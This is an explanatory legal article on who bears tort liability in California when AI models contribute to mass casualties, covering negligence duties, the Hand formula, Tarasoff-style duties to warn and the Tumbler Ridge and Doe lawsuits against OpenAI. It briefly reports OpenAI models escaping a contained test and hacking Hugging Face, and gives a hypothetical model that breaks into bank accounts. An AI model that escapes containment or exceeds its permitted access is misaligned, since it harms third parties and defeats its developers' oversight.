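# Who Is Liable When an AI Model Causes Mass Casualties: Developers, Open-Weight Releasers and Deployers under California Law

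## What is a mass-casualty AI harm, and who could be sued for it?

A mass-casualty AI harm is an event in which an AI model causes many deaths or helps a person cause them. A family that lost someone in such an event would mostly rely on ordinary tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Tort law sets no minimum number of deaths, but some of California's AI safety statutes do. SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. California matters because most of the leading American AI companies are based there and plaintiffs have filed many of the first lawsuits over chatbots in its courts.

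Many of those suits concern the suicide of a single user. Larger harms are so far mostly forecasts. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes that there is no publicly known case of a successful act of biological terrorism carried out with a model's help. He also notes that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point.

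### How a model gets from the developer to the user

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and even the engineers who trained the model can't tell what it will do just by reading them. The developer then trains the model further to add skills and to make it refuse dangerous requests. Other companies may train it again, connect it to tools, or give it standing instructions for their own products.

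The way a developer releases a model determines who can intervene later. In a closed release, outsiders reach the model only through a website or an API, a connection that lets another company's software send it requests. The developer keeps the weights, so it can watch for suspicious requests, cut off users and correct flaws it discovers later. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that a person with modest technical skill can then train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some releases fall in between. Anthropic, for example, gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly.

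Each company or person along this path is a possible defendant.

| Possible defendant | Part in the chain | Control once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and usually builds in the first safeguards | With a closed model, can monitor use, change the model and cut off access |
| Open-weight releaser | Publishes the weights; normally the developer itself | Almost none over copies that others have downloaded |
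| Modifier | Further trains or otherwise alters someone else's model | Depends on whether it runs the altered model itself or passes it on |
| Host | Stores weights for download, or runs a model on its servers for others | Can remove its own copy or stop running the model |
| Deployer | Builds the model into its own product, or uses it in its own operations | Can set the model's instructions, screen customers and close accounts |
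| User | Gives the model a task | Decides what to do with the answer |

One company can have several of the roles in the table. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and also deploys them, and a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own doctors is both modifier and deployer. The table also leaves out some parties in the supply chain. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) mentions cloud-computing providers, chip manufacturers and suppliers of tools for AI agents, but leaves their liability for others to work out.

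Some people in the industry would not extend liability to the model's developer. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that liability should attach to particular applications, not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan thinks it would also be wrong to go to the opposite extreme and make the developer pay for every misuse, because a model that teaches programming well will teach some future thieves, and it would be odd to hold the developer liable for every theft.

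### The routes to mass harm

The most discussed route is misuse, where a user sets out to do harm with a model's help. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a system without carefully checking how people might misuse it. A criminal uses the system to write a destructive computer worm and could not have done so without it. That last detail matters a good deal, because a developer whose model added nothing has a strong argument against liability. Real cases may also depend on what the company knew about the user, which is at issue in the suits against OpenAI over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

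A malfunction can cause harm that nobody intended. In the same article's example, a user asks a model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Nobody dies in that example, but people might if a model malfunctioned while running part of a hospital or a power grid.

Harm can also start before a model has any customers, because developers run their strongest models internally to test them and to speed up their own research. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical worm that escapes from a company's test environment. A similar escape happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a contained test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public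 by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Finally, someone may steal the weights. The thief could be an employee, a criminal group or a foreign government, and could use the model as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The claim against the developer would be that its physical or computer security was inadequate, even though the model itself may have worked as designed.

The route affects which legal theories a plaintiff can use. Ramakrishnan notes that the special rules on defective products fit poorly when the developer never sold or distributed anything, such as when a model is stolen or used internally. Negligence, the tort of failing to take reasonable care, applies to every route.

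### What a plaintiff must prove

Most tort law is common law, which judges developed by deciding cases. A legislature can change it by statute, and California has put its general duty of care into its Civil Code, but courts still decide what that duty requires in new situations. People can therefore sue over a new technology even if no statute specifically covers it. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

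RAND's 2024 primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, divides negligence into duty, breach and two kinds of causation. The list below adds the damage itself. The plaintiff has to establish every item, and on disputed facts has to show that its version is more likely true than not.

- Duty: the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care. This is a question for the judge. The duty can extend to complete strangers, so it doesn't matter that the victims of an attack never used the chatbot. It is at its broadest for physical injury and much narrower for purely financial loss. A shop that loses a week's trade because the police have closed the street may have no claim, while the family of a person killed in that street does.
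- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. This usually goes to the jury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety practices as strong evidence of it.
- Factual causation: the carelessness contributed to the deaths. If the attacker would have done the same thing just as successfully without the model, the claim is in trouble.
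- Proximate causation: the connection is close and foreseeable enough for the law to count it. The obvious difficulty in a misuse case is that a criminal's deliberate choice stands between the company and the deaths.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Strict liability removes breach from this list but leaves most of the rest. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour has to pay, however good the fence was. Whether any such rule applies to AI models is disputed.

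A tort claim is one of several legal actions that might follow a disaster. The injured people or their families bring it and receive the compensation. A regulatory penalty punishes a company for breaking a rule, often whether or not anyone was injured, and the money goes to the public. SB 53, which CBS News' *What to know as hundreds of new California laws take effect* summarises as a set of transparency, reporting and safety requirements, is a law of this type. Under it, a developer that fails to file a required report can owe a penalty even if its model never harmed anybody. In a criminal prosecution, the state must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring a fine or, for an individual, prison. The same event could lead to all three actions. Since a civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution, a family can win one against a defendant whom a jury has acquitted.

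### Who can sue after a death

People who survive an attack can sue for their own injuries. For the dead, California law provides two separate claims.

The first is wrongful death, which belongs to the relatives and compensates them for their losses. The California Supreme Court called it "a creature of statute" in *Justus v. Atchison* (1977), and only the people listed in the statute can bring it, as Advocate's *Wrongful death* explains. The list in section 377.60 of the Code of Civil Procedure begins with the surviving spouse or domestic partner and the children. If the dead person left no children or grandchildren, whoever would inherit without a will can also sue, often the parents. Some other dependants qualify too, but a fiancé or a lifelong friend generally does not. The relatives can recover for lost financial support, funeral costs and the loss of the person's love and companionship,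 but not for grief itself.

The second is a survival claim, in which the estate pursues the claim the dead person would have had. It covers economic losses between the injury and the death, such as medical bills and lost wages. It can also include punitive damages, which a court awards to punish especially bad conduct, if the dead person could have claimed them.

California law traditionally did not allow survival claims to cover the victim's pain before death. A 2021 statute, SB 447, created a temporary exception, but DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that it covers only suits filed before January 1, 2026 and that the old rule has now returned. LegiScan's *CA SB29* (2025) shows that a bill to extend the exception passed the state Senate, then went to the Assembly's inactive file in September 2025. Peverini (2025), in *Wrapping up CAOC's legislative year*, blames Assembly leaders who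 used the bill as a bargaining chip, along with opposition from the medical industry. Peverini is not a neutral source, as legislative director of the trial lawyers' association that sponsored the bill. Under the old rule, if a victim dies after a month of agony, no one can claim damages for that pain, although the victim could have done so after recovering.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer in California trains a model and sells access to it only through an API. A second Californian company, the deployer, builds a chatbot on the model and offers it to the public. A user prepares an attack with the chatbot's help, carries it out in California and kills 60 people. The user has almost no money.

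The example assumes that there were no injured survivors and that the economic loss is $600 million, mainly the support that the dead would have given their families. The non-economic loss is $900 million, all for the families' loss of love and companionship, because a new survival claim can't include the victims' own pain. The total is $1.5 billion, or an average of $25 million per death. These assumed figures keep the arithmetic easy, and a real jury might arrive at very different ones.

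| | Total | Average per death |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | $600 million | $10 million |
| Non-economic loss | $900 million | $15 million |
| All loss | $1.5 billion | $25 million |

The user is plainly liable but can't pay, so the families will seek compensation from the two companies. Whether they would succeed depends on further facts, such as whether the developer had tested the model for this kind of misuse, whether the deployer had weakened the safeguards, and whether either company had seen warning signs in the user's conversations. If the developer had published the weights, the families might also sue whoever modified or hosted the model, and the developer could not have cut off the user's access.

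Scholars differ on how well existing tort law covers such a case. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that it would hold a careless developer liable for misuse, but they stress how little case law there is on general-purpose models. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and tightly limits punitive damages. A statute written for AI could help the 60 families by giving them a new right to sue, or by specifying precautions so that a breach is easier to prove. It could instead create only penalties that the company owes to the state.

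## What care does a developer owe to strangers under California negligence law?

A negligence claim by the 60 families would start from section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872. It makes everyone, including companies, responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, treats section 1714 as already governing careless design, testing and deployment of AI.

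The default duty covers only risks that the defendant created or made worse. Someone who merely fails to protect a stranger from another person's violence usually owes no duty without a special relationship. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.*, a 2023 case about a Covid infection, the California Supreme Court asked whether the defendant's "entire conduct" had created a risk, even if another person was the immediate cause of the injury. It cited an older case in which a radio station owed a duty of care to a driver killed by listeners taking part in its contest.

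The families would argue that the developer likewise created a risk by selling access to a dangerous model. The developer would reply that the attacker created the danger, and that reply is much stronger if the model gave the attacker no useful help.

### When courts make an exception

Courts can exempt a category of conduct from the default duty, using a list of considerations from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). The judge asks whether clear policy considerations justify exempting the whole category, not whether this particular defendant should escape liability. A good deal therefore depends on how the judge describes the category, which could be as broad as "developing AI" or as narrow as "leaving dangerous weights on a badly protected server".

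| Stage | Example of carelessness | What would still have to happen before anyone died |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Improving a model's skill with viruses without planning any safeguards | The developer releases the model or loses control of it, and someone uses it in an attack |
| Testing | Running a hacking test on computers with a weak barrier to the internet | The model gets out and disables something vital, such as a hospital's systems |
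| Storing | Protecting the weights poorly | A thief copies them, and someone uses the copy in an attack |
| Releasing | Selling access without checking that the safeguards work | A user carries out an attack |

None of the leading California cases on these factors concerns an AI model, so applying them to one involves some guesswork.

- Foreseeability of the harm. This is the most important factor, and courts judge it by what people knew at the time. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), where workers had carried asbestos home on their clothes, safety regulations had already alerted companies to the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the AI industry's own warnings about misuse could play a similar role for releases. Theft of valuable weights is foreseeable too, and since the Hugging Face break-in so is an escape from a test. Training is less clear, because a developer may not know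 what a model can do until it has trained it.
- Certainty that the plaintiff suffered an injury. Courts use this mainly to screen claims for intangible harm such as distress. Deaths satisfy it at every stage.
- Closeness of the connection. Other people's decisions weaken the connection unless they were foreseeable. An escape during testing needs no criminal at all, a release needs one, and stolen weights need a thief as well as an attacker. Training is the most remote, since the developer could still add safeguards or keep the model to itself.
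- Moral blame. Ordinary carelessness is generally not enough, according to the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). The court looks for something more, such as knowing about a hidden danger and failing to take reasonable measures. Releasing a model after an alarming test result fits that description, as does ignoring a warning about the security of the weights or the test computers. A decision to train a model doesn't fit it nearly as well.
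- Preventing future harm. Liability usually encourages care, but it can also encourage ignorance. In *Gilead* the court worried that drug companies would avoid early studies whose results might later help plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. That is a reason for caution about judging companies on what they find in training and testing, or know at release. It is a weaker objection to a duty to lock up the weights.
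- Burden on the defendant and consequences for the community. The cost that matters most is the cost of taking care, not of paying damages afterwards. Better locks on weights and test systems cost the public little. A duty not to train or release a model could deprive the public of a useful one.
- Insurance. Courts ask whether defendants can buy cover and at what price. In *Kuciemba* the court had too little information to draw a conclusion, and a judge in an AI case might be in the same position at all four stages.

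Under these factors, a developer would struggle to win an exemption for careless testing or storage. It would have a stronger argument for an exemption for releasing a model without reasonable safeguards, because it could point to the attacker's choice and the model's benefits. A claim that the developer should never have trained the model looks weakest.

### Too many plaintiffs

A court can find that the harm was foreseeable and the defendant deserves some blame, yet still hold that there was no duty, as the California Supreme Court did in *Kuciemba*. Corby Kuciemba sued her husband's employer, alleging that he had caught the coronavirus at a San Francisco building site and brought it home. The employer had allegedly broken a county health order by moving possibly infected workers to the site. She spent weeks in hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Supreme Court says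 woman can't sue spouse's employer over COVID infection* (2023).

The court unanimously refused to recognise a duty to employees' households. Every employer in California would have been a potential defendant, and there could have been millions of plaintiffs. Each case would have needed its own evidence about where the person caught the virus. The court also feared that providers of essential services would slow down or close. It warned that such liability had "the potential to destroy businesses" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2023).

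The invented attack looks more like *Kesner*, the asbestos case in which the court recognised a duty but limited it to members of the worker's household. Few companies train the most capable models, and the 60 victims are easy to identify. The *Kesner* court also refused to rule out a duty because of the size of the compensation bill, so a total of $1.5 billion should not by itself defeat the claim.

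An engineered pandemic would be a much harder case. There might again be millions of plaintiffs, although one problem from *Kuciemba* would be smaller. If the virus came only from the attack, a victim wouldn't need to prove which person passed it on. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because the liability seems "enormous" or "indeterminate". So a developer could owe a duty to the victims of an attack that killed 60 people but not to the victims of one that killed a million. That would be a strange result, but *Kuciemba* gives a defendant some basis to argue for it.

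### Lost business without injury

The default duty does not protect people who lose only money. In October 2015 a storage facility outside Los Angeles began leaking natural gas. The leak lasted four months, and about 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses that had lost their customers sued the gas company, but none claimed that the leak had injured anyone at the business or damaged its property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the company owed them no duty to prevent purely economic loss.

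The main difficulty was deciding where to limit liability. The businesses wanted compensation for everyone trading within five miles of the leak, but the court saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and turn down one at 5.1 miles. Suppliers further away had also lost money, and so had employees. Using the evacuation zone as the boundary might have encouraged companies to keep evacuations small. The main exception to the rule against recovering purely financial losses is for a transaction meant to benefit the plaintiff, as when a notary's mistake costs someone an inheritance.

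This doesn't remove the $600 million of economic loss in the invented case, because that loss follows from the deaths and so is not "purely" economic. But if the attack also closed a port and cost undamaged businesses another $400 million, those businesses would probably recover nothing from the developer in negligence. The court expressly left open how far its reasoning applies in cyberspace, so the outcome is less certain for a business that loses a week's sales because an AI-written worm takes its payment system offline.

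The trial judge in the gas case ruled for the businesses, reasoning that companies would spend too little on precautions unless they had to pay the full cost of their accidents. The Supreme Court accepted that liability encourages care but thought this kind of liability had no workable limit.

### What if the product was not defective?

Developers have a newer argument from *Gilead*, which the court decided on August 3, 2026. Gilead sold an HIV drug called TDF and had tested an alternative, TAF, in a two-week trial with 30 patients. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval for it in 2015. Patients with kidney, bone and tooth injuries alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and had held it back to earn more from TDF. Gilead denied this. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective.

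The plaintiffs lost 6–1. Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules* reports that the decision disposed of thousands of claims. The court applied the *Rowland* factors and held that a drug company owes existing patients no duty in deciding whether and when to release a supposedly safer alternative. Too many steps separated the delay from the injuries, including larger trials, federal approval and the choices of individual doctors.

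The court also expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers owe any such duty beyond making and marketing products without defects, but didn't decide the question. Chief Justice Guerrero would have barred negligence claims against any manufacturer over the use of a product that has no defect. Justice Evans, dissenting, would have kept the ordinary duty for a company that knows it has a significantly safer and equally effective drug.

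For AI, *Gilead* mainly weakens the argument that a developer should have finished a safer model sooner. A claim that it released *this* model without adequate safeguards is different, and the court left ordinary negligent design claims intact. If courts treat models as products, the families may have to call the missing safeguard a defect. That might add little to their task, because negligent design already requires comparing the danger with the cost of a safer design. The defect argument is weaker when a model escapes from a test or a thief steals it, because the harm did not come from anyone using a product on the market.

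Developers will probably also quote the court's view that negligence law is "poorly suited" to judging research decisions made on incomplete evidence. But the comparison with drugs is limited, because the court stressed that federal regulators examine a drug before anyone can sell it, while Ramakrishnan describes advance regulation of frontier models as "anemic".

### How much care is enough?

If the developer owes a duty, the families must still prove that the developer breached it. Lawyers often explain reasonable care with the Hand formula, named after Learned Hand, the federal judge who used it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

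California's Supreme Court described nearly the same balance in *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), a case about the design of a machine. Guerrero quotes the passage in *Gilead*.

Suppose the developer in the invented case could have added a better system for detecting dangerous requests for $20 million. The table shows two versions of the facts. In each, the percentage is the chance that someone uses the model for an attack that causes the $1.5 billion loss.

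| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without the precaution | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss without it | $30 million | $1.5 million |
| Chance with the precaution | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Expected loss with it | $7.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Expected loss saved | $22.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 million | $20 million |
| Careless to omit it? | Yes | No |

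At this price, the precaution is worth taking if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.33 percentage points. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely. If the risk without the precaution was 1.7% instead of 2%, the saving falls to $18 million, which is less than the precaution costs, and the developer was not careless. If the jury relied on the formula alone, a disagreement of 0.3 percentage points between two expert witnesses could decide the case.

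The size of the possible disaster matters just as much. Cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% is worth $20 million if the loss would be $40 billion, or 1,600 deaths at the same $25 million each. A precaution's value should also include any protection it gives against other kinds of attack. B includes the company's spending and the burden on other people, such as the work lost if the new system wrongly blocks thousands of medical researchers.

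A company that considers only the damages it is likely to pay may calculate differently. It can leave out the port's lost trade and the victims' pain before death, since it probably won't have to pay for either, and it can discount the rest by its chance of winning in court.

The jury doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic, and the formula is mostly useful for showing which facts matter.

### Evidence of care, and who has it

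In practice, both sides would spend more time on documents and witnesses than on probabilities. They could start with industry custom. If the other leading developers screen requests for help with biological weapons and the defendant doesn't, its lawyers will have to explain why. Following custom helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee that it wins, because a whole industry can be careless, as Hand pointed out in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. Custom is also an unreliable guide when only a handful of companies do the work and their methods change every few months.

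Danger evaluations test whether a model can help with tasks such as making a pathogen or breaking into a network. Running them before release is evidence of care. But a bad result proves that the company knew about the danger, so it needs to show what it did in response. In the invented case, the families would want to know whether the developer tested for this type of attack, whether the testers seriously tried to get round the safeguards, and whether anyone delayed the release because of the results.

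A developer's published safety framework, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous, can also be evidence for either side. Following a demanding framework supports the developer's case, while breaking it lets victims' families argue that the developer itself had considered the skipped step reasonable. The framework doesn't set the legal standard, however. A developer that kept a weak promise may still have fallen short of ordinary care, and one that promised unusually much could miss its own target without being negligent. Violating a safety statute can be stronger evidence of negligence, or even conclusive evidence.

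Internal warnings may be the most damaging evidence. If the safety team had estimated in a memo that the $20 million system would cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, and a manager had replied that it would delay the launch, the families would hardly need an expert to explain the formula to the jury. Not every worried email proves negligence, since staff at a large company will disagree about almost any release. The jury would have to consider how specific the warning was and whether the managers had a good reason for rejecting it.

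The developer holds nearly all of this evidence. The families can read a published framework, but not the full test results, the records of the attacker's conversations or the messages between managers. To get those, they need discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A developer can try to end the case before discovery by arguing that it owed no duty even if every fact the families allege is true. The businesses in the gas leak case lost at this early stage.

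Even with discovery, the families would need experts who could interpret the tests, and the most qualified people may work for the defendant or its competitors. The families would also have to identify a precaution the company should have taken and show that it would probably have made a difference. If the company never ran the relevant test, there would be no bad result to find, although the failure to test may itself be careless.

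AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't remove these difficulties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis confirms that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. Ramakrishnan proposes letting some cases reach a jury without further evidence of breach when a model plainly malfunctions. That might not help the 60 families, because the chatbot in their case may have done just what its user asked.

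## Must a developer act when it learns that a user is planning violence?

Suppose that two months before the invented attack, an employee of the chatbot company had read the attacker's conversations, thought they looked like a plan and told nobody outside the company. Besides their claim over the weak safeguards, the 60 families could then claim that the company knew and kept quiet. This second claim is harder to win because California courts treat failing to stop someone else's crime differently from creating a danger.

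In the textbook example, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown has no legal duty to help, even with a rope at hand. One reason is that a duty to rescue people restricts freedom more than a duty not to hurt them. The passer-by also leaves the stranger no worse off, and it is hard to explain why this person should be liable when everyone else on the beach is not. These reasons carry less weight when a company's own investigators have singled out an account and read it.

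The distinction between acting and failing to act can also be hard to apply. Courts treat a driver's failure to brake as part of careless driving. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases can similarly argue that the company's silence was part of running a product that had encouraged the user. If they prove the encouragement, the ordinary duty of care applies and they don't need an exception to the no-rescue rule.

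### Tarasoff and its limits

The exceptions mostly depend on a special relationship, which obliges one party to protect others from harm it did not create. The best-known example is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff on October 27, 1969. Her parents alleged that two months earlier he had told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley hospital that he intended to kill her. The campus police briefly detained him at the psychologist's request, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

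The court let the parents pursue a negligence claim against the therapists. It held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. The duty also covers a therapist who "should have determined" the danger, according to Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, a summary for law students. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient, so it applied even though Tarasoff had never been a patient.

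Courts and legislators then narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old within a day of his release. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because the offender hadn't threatened a particular child.

In 1985 the legislature added section 43.92 to the Civil Code. Under it, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect others only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim or victims. A therapist is not liable merely for failing to predict violence. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police fulfills this duty.

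Both limits matter for mass attacks, where the attacker may never name anyone. They also create a problem for plaintiffs who want to extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies. Section 43.92 protects only psychotherapists. If a court extended the duty without the limits, a chatbot company would owe the public more protection than a psychiatrist does, and a judge would probably want a good reason to impose that broader duty.

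### The two-step test

The current framework comes from *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The California Supreme Court said a judge must first look for a special relationship or other circumstances that create a duty to protect. If the judge finds one, the judge then uses the *Rowland* factors to decide whether policy reasons should limit the duty. The governing body had a special relationship with the coach, whose conduct it could control, but the Olympic Committee did not.

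The law firm Severson explains that the *Rowland* factors cannot create a duty if the plaintiff fails at the first step. A developer therefore does not owe a duty merely because an attack was very foreseeable or a precaution would have been cheap. By contrast, the ordinary duty of care exists unless the factors justify an exemption.

Courts look for dependence and control when deciding whether a relationship is special. In a 2018 case about a stabbing in a chemistry laboratory, the California Supreme Court found that universities have a special relationship with their students during class activities, partly because students rely on them for a safe place to learn. A plaintiff can point to the defendant's relationship with either the victim or the attacker. If the defendant is an AI company, the plaintiff will nearly always have to point to its relationship with the attacker, because most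 victims will have had no dealings with the company.

A plaintiff can also pass the first step and lose at the second. Midpage's case summary *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* gives *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007) as an example. A stray bullet from a gang fight hit a resident of a mobile-home park. The court refused to make landlords turn away applicants who seemed to be gang members, partly because landlords would have started rejecting people based on their appearance. An AI company that had to report everyone who seemed dangerous might make similar mistakes.

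### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported 27 wounded.

OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) confirmed in a letter to the Canadian government that staff then reviewed the account for breaches of company policy and for possible referral to the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 and didn't tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

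The plaintiffs allege that, during the review, two employees considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The later complaints also allege that the company's public-relations side overruled the safety team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part. No court has tested either version.

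Fortune (2026) reported that an injured girl's parents sued in British Columbia in March, but the litigation soon moved to California. Families of seven victims sued there in April, and 30 people who had been at the school followed on September 2. Including suits by the province and the school district, the total had reached 41 by November. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, brought one of them, *Stacey v. Altman*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a defendant alongside the company.

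The families' main claims are:

- Negligence, including the failure to warn the police.
- Product liability, on the theory that ChatGPT itself was defective.
- Aiding and abetting the shooting. This normally requires proof that the defendant knew about the specific wrong and gave substantial help, so it is considerably harder to establish than carelessness.

British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. Its complaint alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the national police force, could have prevented the attack (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The attorney general, Niki Sharma, compared the case to the province's suits against opioid manufacturers, as the lawyer Kyla Lee notes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*. The province wants to recover its own costs, including the cost of a new school.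 Recovering them may be difficult under California law if a court treats them as purely economic loss, like the lost trade in the gas leak case.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's factual defence is that the account did not meet its threshold for calling the police. O'Leary wrote that reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. But she also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention a target, a weapon and a time. She said OpenAI would report the same account today.

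The families will want to use that concession, but whether they can could depend on when the company changed its criteria. Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, since companies would otherwise hesitate to make them, but the rules don't bar evidence of earlier changes on that ground. O'Leary dated some of the work on the criteria to "several months" before her February 26 letter, which could place it between the review and the shooting. The families could then ask why nobody rechecked the accounts the company had already closed.

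On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. Its lawyers argued that the company had no duty to warn anyone, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations. They also pointed out that neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Stacey had argued in October that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter.

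The lack of a licence isn't decisive, because *Brown* allows for special relationships beyond the established ones. But the comparison with therapy is weak, because a therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, while OpenAI opened an account for someone it knew almost nothing about. OpenAI's control was also limited, as the second account shows. Stacey's strongest point is that trained people had read the conversations and, if the allegation is true, reached the same conclusion as a therapist in a *Tarasoff* case. That would establish knowledge, but under *Brown* knowledge without a special relationship normally isn't enough to create a duty.

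The families have a better argument if ChatGPT's replies made the shooter more dangerous, because the company would then have helped create the risk. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has called those replies a central issue. In a December 3 order, described in CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that the shooter had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and that ChatGPT had allegedly responded to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

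OpenAI asked to keep the ChatGPT conversations secret, but Judge Corley rejected most of that request and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making explosives. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the plaintiffs must file largely unredacted complaints on December 8. The parties will negotiate over the full logs for a few more weeks.

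The logs may also help OpenAI. Another Infobae report says that the company counted more than 10,000 messages, none of which mentioned the school, and that the shooter's use fell in November 2025 from about 30 messages a day to about three. If that is right, the pupils and staff were not obviously "identifiable" victims. But the shooter was identifiable, and these facts don't rebut the claim that a call to the police in June would have led them to her.

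### Promises, loans and the Doe case

Two other negligence doctrines can create a duty without a therapist-like relationship. The first, negligent undertaking, applies when someone takes on a task that others need for their protection and does it carelessly. The theory has some appeal because OpenAI took on the task of spotting violent users, but the plaintiff must usually also show that the careless work increased the danger, that someone relied on it, or that the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed the victims. Closing an account and then doing nothing probably leaves the public no worse off than if nobody had looked. Reliance would be a better argument if Canadian officials had taken fewer precautions because OpenAI assured them that it reported such users. British Columbia does allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe.

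Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. It is the first claim in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which a woman filed in San Francisco's state court on April 9 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and wrote dozens of fake psychological reports about her, some of which he sent to her family and colleagues.

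According to the complaint, OpenAI closed the man's account on August 28, 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld the ban that day. The next day it restored the account and apologised for its mistake. In November Doe asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. A support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with offences including bomb threats. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an emergency request filed the day after the complaint, her lawyers warned that a court had just ordered his release.

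Doe also pleads ordinary negligence, strict product liability and a breach of California's unfair competition law. Her case avoids much of the difficulty in Tumbler Ridge because restoring an account is an act, not a failure to rescue. OpenAI also knew who the alleged victim was, at least from November. The obvious gap in her evidence is that she has never seen the chat logs. She relies on emails the user copied to her, documents he sent and a screenshot of conversation titles. The "Mass Casualty Weapons" label might have been a false alarm, in which case restoring the account was reasonable at the time. OpenAI would still need to explain why it later failed to act on her complaint.

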